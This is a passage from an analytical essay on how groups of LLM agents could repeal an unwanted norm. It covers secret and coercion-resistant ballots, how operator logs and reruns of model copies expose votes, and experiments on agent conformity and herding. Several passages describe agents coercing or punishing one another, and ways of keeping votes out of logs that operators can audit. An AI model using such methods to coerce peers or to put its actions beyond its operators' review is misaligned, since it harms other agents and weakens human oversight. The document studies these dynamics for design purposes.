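They did this once for the sentence that made the ballot public and once for the sentence about the colleagues' knowledge of the room. Then they compared the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, presumably because both conditions end in the same kind of output. Bito and colleagues think this suggests that the two kinds of conformity have different internal causes, though they say the analysis is still under way. But the early layers mostly reflect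 the words of the prompt, so a sentence about named ballots would affect them differently from one about wall colour even in a model that never conformed.

### What to hide, and until when

Voters can also react to other details. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four agents, each running on a different company's model, answer graduate-level science questions together. At each step an agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and a new answer restarted the voting. By default, answers carried only labels such as "agent1", and agents could not see each other's votes.

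In one variation, each answer carried the name of the model that wrote it. GPT-5 then voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%, and the share of questions that ended in a tie rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. All 46 ties involved at least one agent that had voted for its own answer. GPT-5's answer won on 40.9% of questions, up from 29.8%. The names showed who wrote each answer but not who voted for it, so this variation did not test what happens when agents can see each other's votes.

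In another variation, agents saw the earlier votes and the reasons for them. The answer that got the first vote won on 67.8% of questions, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. For GPT-5's answers, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Some agents wrote that they were choosing an answer because it already had the majority. The increase probably reflects herding, since a good answer could also attract both the first vote and later ones when votes were hidden.

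Bito and colleagues found a similar effect of reputation. When the prompt described past meetings in which others had backed a particular speaker, four of the six models followed that speaker more often. Three also tended to follow a stranger who wore a shirt of the same colour as the popular speaker's.

Neither study involved a rule that agents enforce, but together they suggest what a ballot on the sign-off line should conceal:

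| Detail | How long to hide it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the vote | Permanently | Supporters could punish the proposer, and voters may judge the name instead of the rule |
| Votes cast so far | Until voting closes | Later voters follow early ones |
| Who voted for what | Permanently | Supporters could punish opponents afterwards |
| Who took part | Permanently, where possible | Supporters could order opponents not to vote |
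| Written reasons | Permanently, unless voters pick from a fixed list | An agent's wording can identify it |
| The result | Until voting closes | Everyone needs to know whether the rule still holds |

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for agents that jointly maintain a body of knowledge, recommends hiding votes from the other voters until the deadline. The software that runs the conversation can hold the votes back, or the agents can use a commit-reveal scheme. In that scheme, each agent publishes a hash before the deadline, which is a code computed from its vote and a random number. After the deadline it reveals the vote and the number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. Without the random number, anyone could work out a vote between two options early by computing the hash of each and comparing.

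Commit-reveal prevents herding, but once the votes are revealed, supporters can see who dissented. That may be acceptable when a group is judging an article's accuracy, but in a vote on an unpopular norm, dissenters are in danger mainly after the count. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that publishing individual votes helps auditors but invites retaliation, and suggests a compromise in which votes are anonymous and each agent can verify that its own vote was counted correctly.

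### What secrecy needs beyond a promise

Anonymity starts with breaking the link between a vote and its voter. Electronic voting schemes often do this with a mix network, a chain of servers that each shuffle a batch of encrypted ballots and re-encrypt them so that they look different. Unless all the servers collude, nobody can trace a decrypted vote back to the agent that cast it.

Even then, a voter may be able to prove how it voted, for example by showing the random number it used to encrypt the ballot. Benaloh and Tuinstra (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that all earlier verifiable voting schemes allowed this. Such a proof, called a receipt, makes it possible to buy or extort votes, because the buyer or extorter can check how the voter voted. A paper ballot cast in a booth leaves no receipt, so a voter can promise to vote one way and then vote another. Later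 researchers showed that Benaloh and Tuinstra's own scheme also left a receipt, which suggests that receipt-freeness is hard to achieve.

Agents would have uses for receipts that show how they voted. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), language-model agents elect a manager every five rounds, and candidates can send private offers to individual voters. A candidate who cannot verify a vote has to take the voter's word that it voted as agreed.

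Receipt-freeness doesn't prevent every form of pressure. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes three others, in which a coercer orders a voter to abstain, to fill in its ballot at random, or to hand over its voting key. The coercer doesn't need to know how the voter would have voted. If the 20 supporters can see who takes part and frighten 61 of the 80 opponents into staying away, the line survives by 20 votes to 19. If they instead make all 80 opponents vote at random, about 40 of those votes will go to the line, which then wins by roughly 60 to 40.

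Juels and colleagues call a scheme coercion-resistant if a voter can appear to obey and still vote as it likes. In their formal test, a coin flip decides whether the voter obeys the coercer or secretly evades it, and the coercer has to guess which happened from everything that is public. The scheme passes if the coercer does essentially no better than someone who sees only the final totals. In *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, Ali and Murray (2016) write that a coercion-resistant scheme is also receipt-free, and that a receipt-free scheme also keeps the ballot secret.

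Voters also need to be able to check the count, or whoever counts in secret can announce any result. Schemes usually rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) explains that voters may have to use such a proof to show that an encrypted ballot contains a valid vote, because a malformed ballot might exploit a weakness in the count. Secrecy and checking conflict, because evidence that convinces a voter that its vote was counted might also convince a coercer.

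### A vote that can be replaced

*VoteAgain* (Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso, 2020) handles coercion by letting each voter vote as often as it likes and counting only its last ballot. Suppose reviewer R3, who supports the line, orders reviewer R17 to vote for it and demands to see everything R17 does. The voting would then go as follows.

1. Before voting opens, a polling authority assigns every reviewer a random identifier and a random starting number, and shows them to nobody. R17 gets 531 and 40.
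2. R17 proves its identity to the authority and receives a one-time token that contains 531 and 40 in encrypted form. The authority then raises R17's number to 41. R17 encrypts a vote for the line while R3 watches, signs it with the token and posts it on a public board from which nobody can delete anything.
3. Once R3 has gone, R17 asks for another token and posts a vote to drop the line. The new ballot carries the number 41. Because the identifier is encrypted afresh each time, R3 cannot tell from the board that the two ballots have the same author.
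4. After the deadline, a tally server shuffles all the ballots and decrypts the identifiers and numbers, but not the votes. It finds two ballots from 531 and keeps number 41.
5. Several trustees, each holding part of a key, shuffle the remaining ballots again and decrypt the votes. The server and the trustees publish zero-knowledge proofs that they followed the rules.

R3 could still order R17 to cast an unusual number of ballots, such as 1,009, and look for a group of that size after step 4. If there is none, R17 must have voted again. To prevent this, Lueks and colleagues have the server add dummy ballots before it shuffles. Suppose two voters cast four ballots in total, and R3 has ordered R17 to cast two. If R17 obeys, the groups have sizes 2 and 2, and if it votes once more, they have sizes 3 and 1. The server adds dummy voters with 1 and 3 ballots in the first case and 2 and 2 in the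 second, so R3 sees groups of 1, 2, 2 and 3 either way. Encrypted tags let the server prove that it dropped no real vote and counted no dummy.

The scheme requires a good deal of trust. A dishonest polling authority could vote in the reviewers' names, and if the authority or the tally server leaked what it knows, R3 could find out that R17 had voted again. The votes stay secret as long as enough trustees are honest. R17 must also have a moment away from R3 between the coerced vote and the deadline, and R3 must be unable to copy whatever R17 uses to prove its identity. Estonia has used a form of re-voting in national elections for years, but its system does not let everyone verify the count, according to *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024).

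Lueks and colleagues' VoteAgain relies on a trusted tally server to make large elections practical. They estimate that an older re-voting scheme, which compares every ballot with every other, would take 1.8 years on one processor core for the 176,574 voters of an Iowa caucus, while VoteAgain would take less than 14 minutes. A group of 100 reviewers that cast one ballot each would need only 4,950 comparisons, so it could use the older scheme, in which the trustees share the work that VoteAgain gives to one server. However, the older scheme also needs a channel that hides who is posting.

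Juels and colleagues proposed fake credentials instead. A coerced voter hands over a false voting key that looks real. The talliers later discard the votes cast with it, without revealing which votes they were. The voter has to hide its real key and lie convincingly about the false one, and an agent whose memory the coercer can read would struggle to do either. Re-voting suits agents better because R17 can obey every order and store nothing incriminating. But *TRIP* (2022), which favours fake credentials, points out that re-voting doesn't protect a voter whose coercer stays until the polls close.

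An organiser that can't prevent coercion may still be able to measure it. The *Survey on Remote Electronic Voting* (2017) describes coercion evidence, a test that uses the public record to put an upper limit on the share of coerced votes. If at most ten of 100 reviewers voted under coercion, an 80–20 result stands however they were told to vote, but a 52–48 result would have to be set aside because those ten votes could have decided it.

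### Logs, operators and reruns

These schemes assume that voters can keep some things secret, but agents often can't, because the operator (whoever runs the model) usually stores the model's input and output text. If R17 tells R3 that it voted for the line, R3 has no proof, because R17 could be lying. A log kept by the operator's software is better evidence because R17 cannot edit it, so anyone who can read the log has a receipt for R17's vote.

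New tools for checking that a provider runs the model it claims to run would make such receipts stronger. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that gives each output a receipt recording the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices). In its developers' own test, 10,000 runs on two separate machines matched exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens were the same when someone reran a model with the same input and seed, so the text is itself evidence of how it was produced. A customer can use this evidence to check whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model, and R3 can use it to confirm that the logged answer in a vote is genuine.

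The simplest remedy is to ask for the vote in a separate call, pass the answer straight to the ballot software and store neither the answer nor the seed. R17 then has no memory of its vote to reveal, but nobody can investigate a disputed vote. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a vote came from the right model without revealing the vote, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a one-word vote would take about 44 minutes to prove and 100 votes about three days. Larger models or long inputs would presumably take much longer.

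No arrangement of this kind hides the vote from the operator. R17's model computes the answer on the operator's hardware before it is encrypted, so encryption hides the vote only from the other reviewers and outsiders. If several companies run the reviewers, each can see only its own agents' votes, but the ballot is harder to organise. Most groups will have to trust the operator, which may be acceptable for the sign-off line, since the penalties come from other reviewers.

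R3 might not need the log of the vote. If R3 can use the same model and read R17's instructions and history, it can ask copies of R17 the ballot question, just as an organiser can question agents rebuilt from saved logs. Suppose 19 out of 20 copies vote to drop the line. R3 then knows R17's likely view before the ballot opens, and can punish R17 for it without knowing its vote.

Ordinary variation between runs does little to protect a secret ballot. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most such variation to the load on the server, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together and therefore how it rounds numbers. These tiny rounding differences can change the course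 of a long text, but they would change a one-word vote only if the two options were almost tied. Engineers can also remove the differences, which now slows a model by about 34% on average, compared with an earlier figure of 61.5%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

Deliberate randomness helps somewhat more. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, an AI agent, before choosing a move. If the simulator can predict the agent's random numbers, it learns the exact move. Otherwise it learns only the probability of each move. In rock-paper-scissors against an agent that plays each move equally often, a simulator that learns the exact move wins every game, while one that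 learns only the probabilities gains nothing.

However, a reviewer that votes to drop the line 95% of the time can't easily deny voting that way. The ballot software could use randomised response, reversing each vote with a probability of 25%. With 80 opponents, about 65 votes would still go against the line, and the repeal would fail less than one time in a thousand. With 55 opponents, the expected number would be 52.5, and the repeal would fail about one time in three. The random reversals would let R17 deny its vote, but they wouldn't protect it from a supporter that punishes it for the view revealed by a rerun.

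Reruns also weaken the cryptographic schemes. Juels and colleagues observe that no voting scheme can resist a coercer who already knows how everyone else will vote. If R3 has rerun the other reviewers and correctly expects 79 votes against the line without R17's, R3 can tell from a published total of 80 that R17 disobeyed, however well the scheme hid its ballot. Copies of a single model are especially easy to predict. The organiser can protect R17 by publishing only whether the repeal passed, because R3 can then infer R17's vote only if it was decisive. But the reviewers would have to trust the total unless the talliers could prove that it passed the threshold without disclosing it, which complicates the scheme further.

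The most effective defence is to keep R17's context from R3. If each reviewer has instructions or notes that its colleagues never see, the colleagues can only rerun an approximation of that reviewer. But many groups of agents rely on openness, because reviewers that can read each other's logs can catch each other's mistakes. The organiser could hide only the logs that bear on the rule, or have agents vote before they start sharing logs. It is unclear how much privacy is enough, because there seems to be no published test of how well a copy of an agent can predict its vote when given only part of its context. An experimenter could easily test this by giving copies none, half or all of each reviewer's history and comparing their answers with the reviewers' votes.

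## Telling the group what its members think

A count of how many reviewers object to the sign-off line changes nothing while only the organiser knows it. The next step is to publish the count, so that reviewers who see how many others object can stop adding the line and stop marking down authors who omit it. Publishing people's hidden opinions has sometimes changed their behaviour a good deal, but often hardly at all. Two studies from 2026 tested something similar with language-model agents and got very different results.

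### Correcting beliefs among people

The clearest success comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. They met in groups of 30 from the same part of the city, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though the closest guess won a prize.

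The survey software then showed half of the men, chosen at random, a chart of the answers from their own session. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the men who saw the chart signed their wives up, compared with 23% of those who didn't see it. The chart increased sign-ups only among men who had underestimated the others' support.

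Three to five months later, men who had seen the chart still rated their neighbours as more supportive than the other men did. About 16% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men, and about 6% said their wives had been interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more wives took such jobs, and it had lost about a quarter of the men by then.

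In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of these women, 33% chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others.

A man who saw the chart did not know who else had seen it and had not been told what the others would do. He could still act, because signing up cost him $5 and didn't require anyone else to go first. He had presumably feared disapproval, and the chart showed that there would be less of it than he had expected. The reviewers are in a similar position if most of the punishment they expect is imaginary. If the other opponents really do mark down omissions, the reviewers have more to fear than the men in Riyadh did.

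In 1993, Prentice and Miller found that students thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were themselves. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling students about this would make them drink less. In their first weeks at Princeton, groups of new students discussed either this finding or how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the finding reported 3.10 drinks a week, and those who had discussed responsible decisions reported 5.05.

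This result is fragile. Only 143 of the 452 students took part in the follow-up, and the difference just reached statistical significance (p = .05). The researchers also assigned whole residential groups to a discussion but analysed the students as if each had been assigned individually, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

The two kinds of discussion also left students with similar beliefs about how comfortable the average student was with drinking. Schroeder and Prentice think that hearing about other students' doubts made the norm less influential, rather than correcting those beliefs. If they are right, a published count could help by showing that support for a rule is not unanimous, even if readers soon forget the number.

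Larger trials have mostly had disappointing results. Some colleges run campaigns that publish accurate survey figures on student drinking. *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns* (DeJong, Schneider and colleagues, 2006) randomly assigned 18 colleges to run such a campaign or serve as controls. DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2009) reported a second trial, at 14 sites, under the same title with the subtitle *A Replication Failure*. The broadest evidence comes from *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own*, a 2015 review of 70 studies with 44,958 students by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Four months or more after receiving information about their peers, students were having about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from a baseline of 13.7. The effect on binge drinking was only 0.06 of a standard deviation. Cochrane judged these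 effects too small to matter in practice and warned that weaknesses in the studies may have exaggerated them.

The drinking programmes mainly corrected beliefs about how much other students drink, while the men in Riyadh learned what others approved of. This may explain part of the difference in results, if Bicchieri is right that statistics about behaviour are not enough. Students also drink because they enjoy it, which a poll doesn't change. Opponents of the sign-off line have no similar reason to keep adding it, so the Saudi result is probably the better guide to what publishing the reviewers' views could achieve.

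### Agents that hide an assigned objection

The closest test of publication among agents is the study by YS in which 16 of 20 agents privately opposed a policy. Its 100 scenarios cover ten areas where psychologists have documented pluralistic ignorance, such as campus life, the workplace and politics. YS wrote one scenario for each area, and GPT-5.4 generated the other 90. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association considers phasing out petrol leaf blowers within two years. Its president has endorsed the plan and several well-known members have praised it, so objectors may seem to be against the environment. The opponents privately worry about the cost to homeowners and small landscaping crews.

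Each opponent's prompt contained its objection, a reason to think that most others supported the policy, and an instruction to share its thoughts while fitting in. The four supporters were told to voice their support. Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of the first two rounds, and each read the whole conversation so far before speaking. A message from a lone objector followed, and then two more rounds with ten speakers each.

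A program scored every statement from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour) by looking for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable". An opponent counted as conforming if its statements scored zero or higher, so an agent that avoided the issue also counted as conforming. On this measure, between 64% and 94% of opponents conformed, depending on the model. With two of the models, most opponents conformed in every one of the 100 scenarios. With GPT-4o-mini, which had the least conformity, most opponents conformed in 69 scenarios.

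Conformity averaged 96% in scenarios about social relationships, 90% in workplace scenarios and 78% in political ones. The source of the policy mattered much less. Conformity averaged 88% when a few people had mentioned the policy casually, and no stronger form of backing, including an order from the top, produced a higher average. A custom that nobody ordered, like the sign-off line, might therefore be as hard to challenge as a formal rule.

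YS then removed the line about others' support, the instruction to fit in, or both, to see how much of the conformity came from the prompt. The table shows the percentage of opponents that conformed.

| Model | Full prompt | Without the line about others' support | Without the instruction to fit in | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 63 | 52 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 | 97 | 90 | 89 |
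| Qwen3 235B | 82 | 77 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 84 | 65 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 79 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94 | 92 | 94 | 92 |

YS concludes that the conformity arises from the conversation, not just from agents following instructions. The Kimi figures support this, since they hardly change. But the prompts without either line still described who had backed the policy and told the supporters to speak up. In the leaf-blower scenario, that description also includes the social risk of objecting. Llama and GPT-4o-mini ended up barely above 50%, on a measure that counts neutral statements as conformity. DeepSeek conformed more once its prompt no longer said that others supported the policy, which is hard to explain and suggests that small changes in wording can shift these rates for unrelated reasons.

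After the discussion, YS asked the opponents in three of the models what percentage of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, but GPT-4o-mini agents guessed 66% on average, GPT-4o agents 49% and Kimi agents 42%. So besides keeping quiet, the opponents had misjudged the group, which the definition of pluralistic ignorance requires. YS also reports that only 0.1% of the Kimi agents guessed below 50%, which is impossible if their average guess was 42%, unless the two figures cover different sets of answers.

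### What one speaker can say

YS gave the lone objector one of three messages. In the weakest, the objector admitted to having concerns and asked whether anyone else did. In the second, it claimed to have talked privately with several people who shared its concerns. In the third, it said, "I conducted an anonymous poll and 80% of us privately oppose this". The third message was true, because 16 of the 20 agents opposed the policy. A scenario counted as a cascade if open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points afterwards. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios were cascades.

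| Message | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone objector | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| "Several people share my concerns" | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| A claimed poll with 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

In the four other models, which YS tested only with the lone objector, cascades followed in 6% to 26% of scenarios.

The poll claim did clearly worse than the vaguer claim only in GPT-4o, where it also did worse than a lone objector. In Llama, the gap between the two claims (47% and 36%) is small enough to be chance, and the poll claim still produced four times as many cascades as the lone objector. The GPT-4o-mini results are too noisy to rank the messages, since YS found cascades in 14% of scenarios with a lone objector in these runs but in only 3% to 7% in others. The finding that a poll claim works less well than a vaguer one therefore depends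 largely on GPT-4o.

That model still needs an explanation, and part of it may be that the agents didn't believe the claim. They had already read 16 messages, most of them neutral or supportive, and the only evidence for the poll was one speaker's word. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that most of the group objects, and that a speaker is three times as likely to announce such a poll when this is true as when it is false. The announcement would raise the agent's estimate to 25%. An announcement from a source 50 times as likely to make it when it is true would raise the estimate to about 85%.

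The agents also had a reason to doubt the poll, because the published discussion prompts include no record of the private question that YS had asked each of them beforehand. An agent told about an anonymous poll of "us" would not have remembered answering one, whereas the men in Riyadh had all just filled in the survey whose results they saw. The vaguer claim is easier to believe in this respect, since a speaker could have talked to several people without talking to everyone.

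None of the three messages said what anyone would do next, so this omission alone cannot explain why the poll claim did worse than the others. The omission would probably matter more in a group with ratings, since objectors among YS's agents risked nothing worse than looking difficult.

YS thinks that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. A speaker who mentions several like-minded people shows a hesitant agent that it has company, whereas a percentage doesn't identify anyone who might speak next. The data are consistent with this but don't test it, because the messages differed in more than one way. To separate the explanations, a speaker could claim that "16 of the people here" share its concerns, which combines a number with a mention of like-minded people.

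The scoring may have contributed too. The program counted the word "concerns" as opposition, and both the lone objector and the speaker who mentioned several others used it. A polite reply that repeated the word could have counted towards a cascade, while a reply that asked how the poll was run might have scored as neutral. The poll claim contained "oppose", which also counted as opposition, but a supporter seems less likely to repeat that word out of politeness. YS compared the program's scores with human judgements only for GPT-4o-mini. The two agreed on 82% of classifications and gave the same number of cascades, but this doesn't rule out a problem with the other models or messages.

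YS suggests that GPT-4o agents cascade so readily because they misjudge the group badly, and learning the truth therefore moves them further. But Kimi agents misjudged it more and never moved, and GPT-4o agents moved least when the speaker told them the true figure. YS does not report the agents' estimates after the poll claim, so it is unclear whether they disbelieved it or believed it and carried on regardless. If Kimi agents believed it, something other than a false belief about the others was keeping them quiet, and publishing the group's views would not help a group of them.

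The study is also limited in other ways in what it can show about publication. The researcher assigned the objections, and an agent may hold an assigned view more or less firmly than one it reached itself. Only 20 speaking turns followed the message, about one per agent, so a slow cascade would have had no time to develop. The tests of the three messages also apparently kept the instruction to fit in, since the figures for the lone objector match those from the main experiment. Llama's conformity fell from 92% to 55% without that instruction, so the poll claim might have worked much better if the agents had not been told to fit in.

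### Showing agents one another's decisions

In a second study, disclosure reversed most of the harm done by misleading comments. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of four agents, all running on the same model, 480 scenarios about financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, health privacy or workplace safety. In each scenario, an agent had to choose whether to approve the case, block it or send it for further review, and one of these choices was correct.

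In one scenario, a bank considers a $5 million transfer for a client in the blockchain business. The client's paperwork is complete, but the money passes through several new anonymous wallets and the explanation is vague, so the correct decision is to send the transfer for review.

Each agent first decided alone. It then reread the case with comments supposedly from the other agents, which the researchers had written to hint at a particular wrong decision without stating a vote. In the bank scenario, for example, one comment pointed out that the client had provided all the required documents. The agent decided again and estimated what the other agents had privately decided. Finally, the researchers showed it the others' actual first decisions, which the prompt described as "true", and asked for a last decision. The agents never saw the correct answer.

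The table shows how often the agents were right, as a percentage. Of the agents that were right alone and wrong after the comments, the last column shows the share that were right again at the end.

| Model | Alone | After the comments | After disclosure | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 78.2 | 94.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |
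| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 72.5 | 97.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4 | 76.0 | 59.3 | 75.3 | 97.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7 | 47.0 | 62.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 99.6 |

The comments lowered accuracy in every model, by up to 47.8 points. With Qwen 2.5 7B, in 47.3% of scenarios at least three of the four agents were right when answering alone, but at most one was right after the comments. With neutral comments, the agents chose the hinted wrong decision much less often, in 6% to 20% of cases.

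The agents' estimates of what the others had decided were also wrong 56% to 77% of the time, while random guessing among three options would be wrong about 67% of the time. But the prompt told them to base these estimates only on the comments, which the researchers had written to mislead, so an agent that read the comments sensibly would have made the same mistakes.

The disclosure resembles a published poll, but it may have worked for another reason. The other agents were right most of the time, so their first decisions were evidence about the correct answer. An agent could recover by copying them, regardless of what it thought the group approved of. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge this and do not attribute the recovery to corrected beliefs about the group.

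The reported figures fit copying fairly well, but they would also fit agents returning to their own first judgements. A Qwen 2.5 7B agent was right 77% of the time when alone, and the agents scored 77.1% after disclosure. If the other three agents had made their mistakes independently, at least two of them would have been right about 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the majority of them would have done better than it did alone. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, following the others would give 77%, the same score as returning to a first judgement.

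Disclosure can also do harm, as it did with Llama 3.1 8B. It repaired 62.3% of the errors that the comments had caused, which alone would have raised the model's accuracy by about 10 points. But accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.1%, so at least 14 of every 100 decisions must have changed from right to wrong. Researchers could test for copying directly by looking at cases in which most of the group had decided wrongly on their own. Agents that had been right and then switched to the majority's wrong decision would probably be copying. The published recovery rate excludes these cases because it counts only agents that the comments had misled.

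The experiment also differs from a dispute over a norm in other ways. Agents were not told that anyone would see their second decision, although the output format called it "public", and they were not shown their first decision. An agent that changed its answer may therefore have been persuaded rather than hiding a private view. A dispute over the sign-off line also has no correct answer that the other agents' decisions could reveal.

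One control condition, which can be compared with YS's poll claim, replaced the comments with a single sentence stating that a majority of the other agents supported the wrong decision. Agents chose that decision in 15% to 61% of cases, again more often than after neutral comments. Like YS's claim, this one was unsupported, and it was false, but it came from the prompt rather than from another participant. Agents may find a statement about their colleagues more convincing when it comes from the system. The two studies differ in too many other respects to establish this, but it fits the simplest explanation of why YS's poll claim did so poorly.

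### What a published result has to contain

Before a poll result can persuade a reviewer to leave out the line, the reviewer has to believe the result, see that enough others object, and have some reason to expect that leaving out the line will no longer do it much harm. A claim that "most of us are against this" doesn't meet any of these conditions.

A fellow reviewer may have a reason to invent a poll, so it is better for the software that ran the poll to post the result. The channel should be one that reviewers can read but not write to, and each reviewer should know that the others read it too. The notice should give the exact question, the date and the number of agents that answered. Every reviewer should also keep a record that it was asked for its view, but not of its answer, so that it can recognise the poll when it reads the notice. The organiser should promise in advance to publish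 the result, whatever it is. Otherwise reviewers may take a missing result to mean that the norm is popular.

The notice must state the size of the majority, because "most reviewers object" could mean 51, well short of the critical mass of 71 in the 100-agent model. If the notice reports 60 objectors, each of them can work out that a joint move would fail unless the organiser also lowers the penalty.

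An exact count can expose individuals, as it can in a ballot, so the notice could instead say that at least 75 of the 100 reviewers object. That is still above 71, and the notice would be the same whether the true count was 79 or 80. If the count comes from randomised response or an internal reading, the notice should also give the range of error, and the lower end of that range has to exceed the critical mass. A direct poll that finds 80 objections meets this condition. An estimate of 80 from randomised response at p = 0.75 does not, so publishing it could encourage a move that fails.

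The most useful part of the notice is the part about future enforcement. An organiser who controls the ratings can state this as a fact, for example that from Monday the scheduler will ignore any low rating given for a missing line. Opponents then don't need to guess what the others will do. However, the scheduler must be able to recognise such ratings even when supporters give a different reason for them.

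An organiser that does not control the ratings can ask about intentions in the same poll: "If at least 70 other reviewers stopped marking down missing lines, would you stop too?" Suppose 75 of the 80 opponents say yes. Each of the 75 can then expect 74 others to stop and 25 to go on punishing, so by dropping the norm it would gain 3 points and lose about 2.5. But the answers are not binding. If reviewers suspect that one in ten of the others will not follow through, the expected loss rises to about 3.3 points, and an opponent that calculates this will keep following the norm. If the penalty were capped at 6 points, the expected loss would be about 2 points even with this doubt. Without a cap, the organiser needs binding answers, which conditional pledges are meant to provide.

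A complete notice might read, "On 2 March this system asked all 100 reviewers, each in a separate call, whether authors should have to add the sign-off line. All 100 answered, and at least 75 said no. From 9 March, the scheduler will ignore ratings that cite a missing line."

The notice also has to stay where agents will read it. If reviewers remember only the last few rounds of messages, as the agents in Huang and colleagues' discussions did, a notice that the software posts once will soon disappear from their context, while the old habit remains visible in every change they review. The organiser could instead put the notice in the reviewers' standing instructions, where new reviewers would also see it and be less likely to relearn the rule from old logs.

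No published experiment seems to have tested these elements separately. A simple design would use four groups of reviewers that can mark one another down and that mostly object to a rule. A fellow reviewer would announce the count in two of the groups, and the software would announce it in the other two. One group in each pair would also learn that the scheduler will ignore ratings given for breaking the rule. The researchers would count the low ratings agents give for violations, which show more than what the agents say about the rule. After the announcement, they should also ask each agent how many of the others it expects to go on punishing violations. If that number drops but the low ratings do not, the agents have believed the announcement, and something other than fear of the group is keeping the norm in place.

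## Commitments that take effect together

Suppose all 100 reviewers have read the poll's finding that at least 75 of them object to the sign-off line, and each knows that the others have read it. Every opponent can still wait for the others to stop first. Going first alone often doesn't help, since a lone objector started a cascade in fewer than half of YS's scenarios, whichever model the agents ran on.

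A conditional pledge lets opponents of a norm promise to drop it without having to be the first to do so. Each signer agrees to the sentence "I will stop adding the line and stop marking down authors who omit it, if at least 70 other reviewers sign." The threshold comes from the 100-agent model, where dropping the norm benefits an opponent only if 71 opponents do it together.

### Signing the pledge

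1. The software that runs the pledge sends all 100 reviewers the text, the threshold of 71 signers and a deadline.
2. It asks each reviewer in a separate call to sign or decline. Everyone has to answer, so the act of answering reveals nothing.
3. It seals the answers, publishes no running total and keeps each answer out of the reviewer's own memory.
4. At the deadline it counts the signatures. If there are 70 or fewer, it announces that the pledge has failed and deletes them.
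5. If there are 71 or more, it posts all the names and the new rule in a single notice, which every reviewer sees before its next task.

If 60 reviewers sign, the pledge fails and they carry on as before. If those 60 stopped anyway, the other 40 would punish them, and each of the 60 would lose about 4 points and gain 3.

If 75 sign, each signer faces 25 punishers, so it gains 3 points and loses about 2.5. The five opponents that didn't sign face 24 punishers each, so they stop as well, which leaves only the 20 supporters enforcing the norm.

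In the model, an opponent never does worse by signing. If fewer than 70 others sign, its signature has no effect. If exactly 70 do, its signature ends the norm, and if more do, the norm ends anyway. But an opponent might prefer to let the others sign and join them later, to keep its name off the list that supporters will read. If ten of the 80 opponents do this, only 70 sign and the pledge fails.

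### Assurance contracts and escrows

Economists call this arrangement an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. An assurance contract can fail simply because people expect it to. If every opponent thinks that only 40 will sign, signing looks harmless but pointless, and many may not bother.

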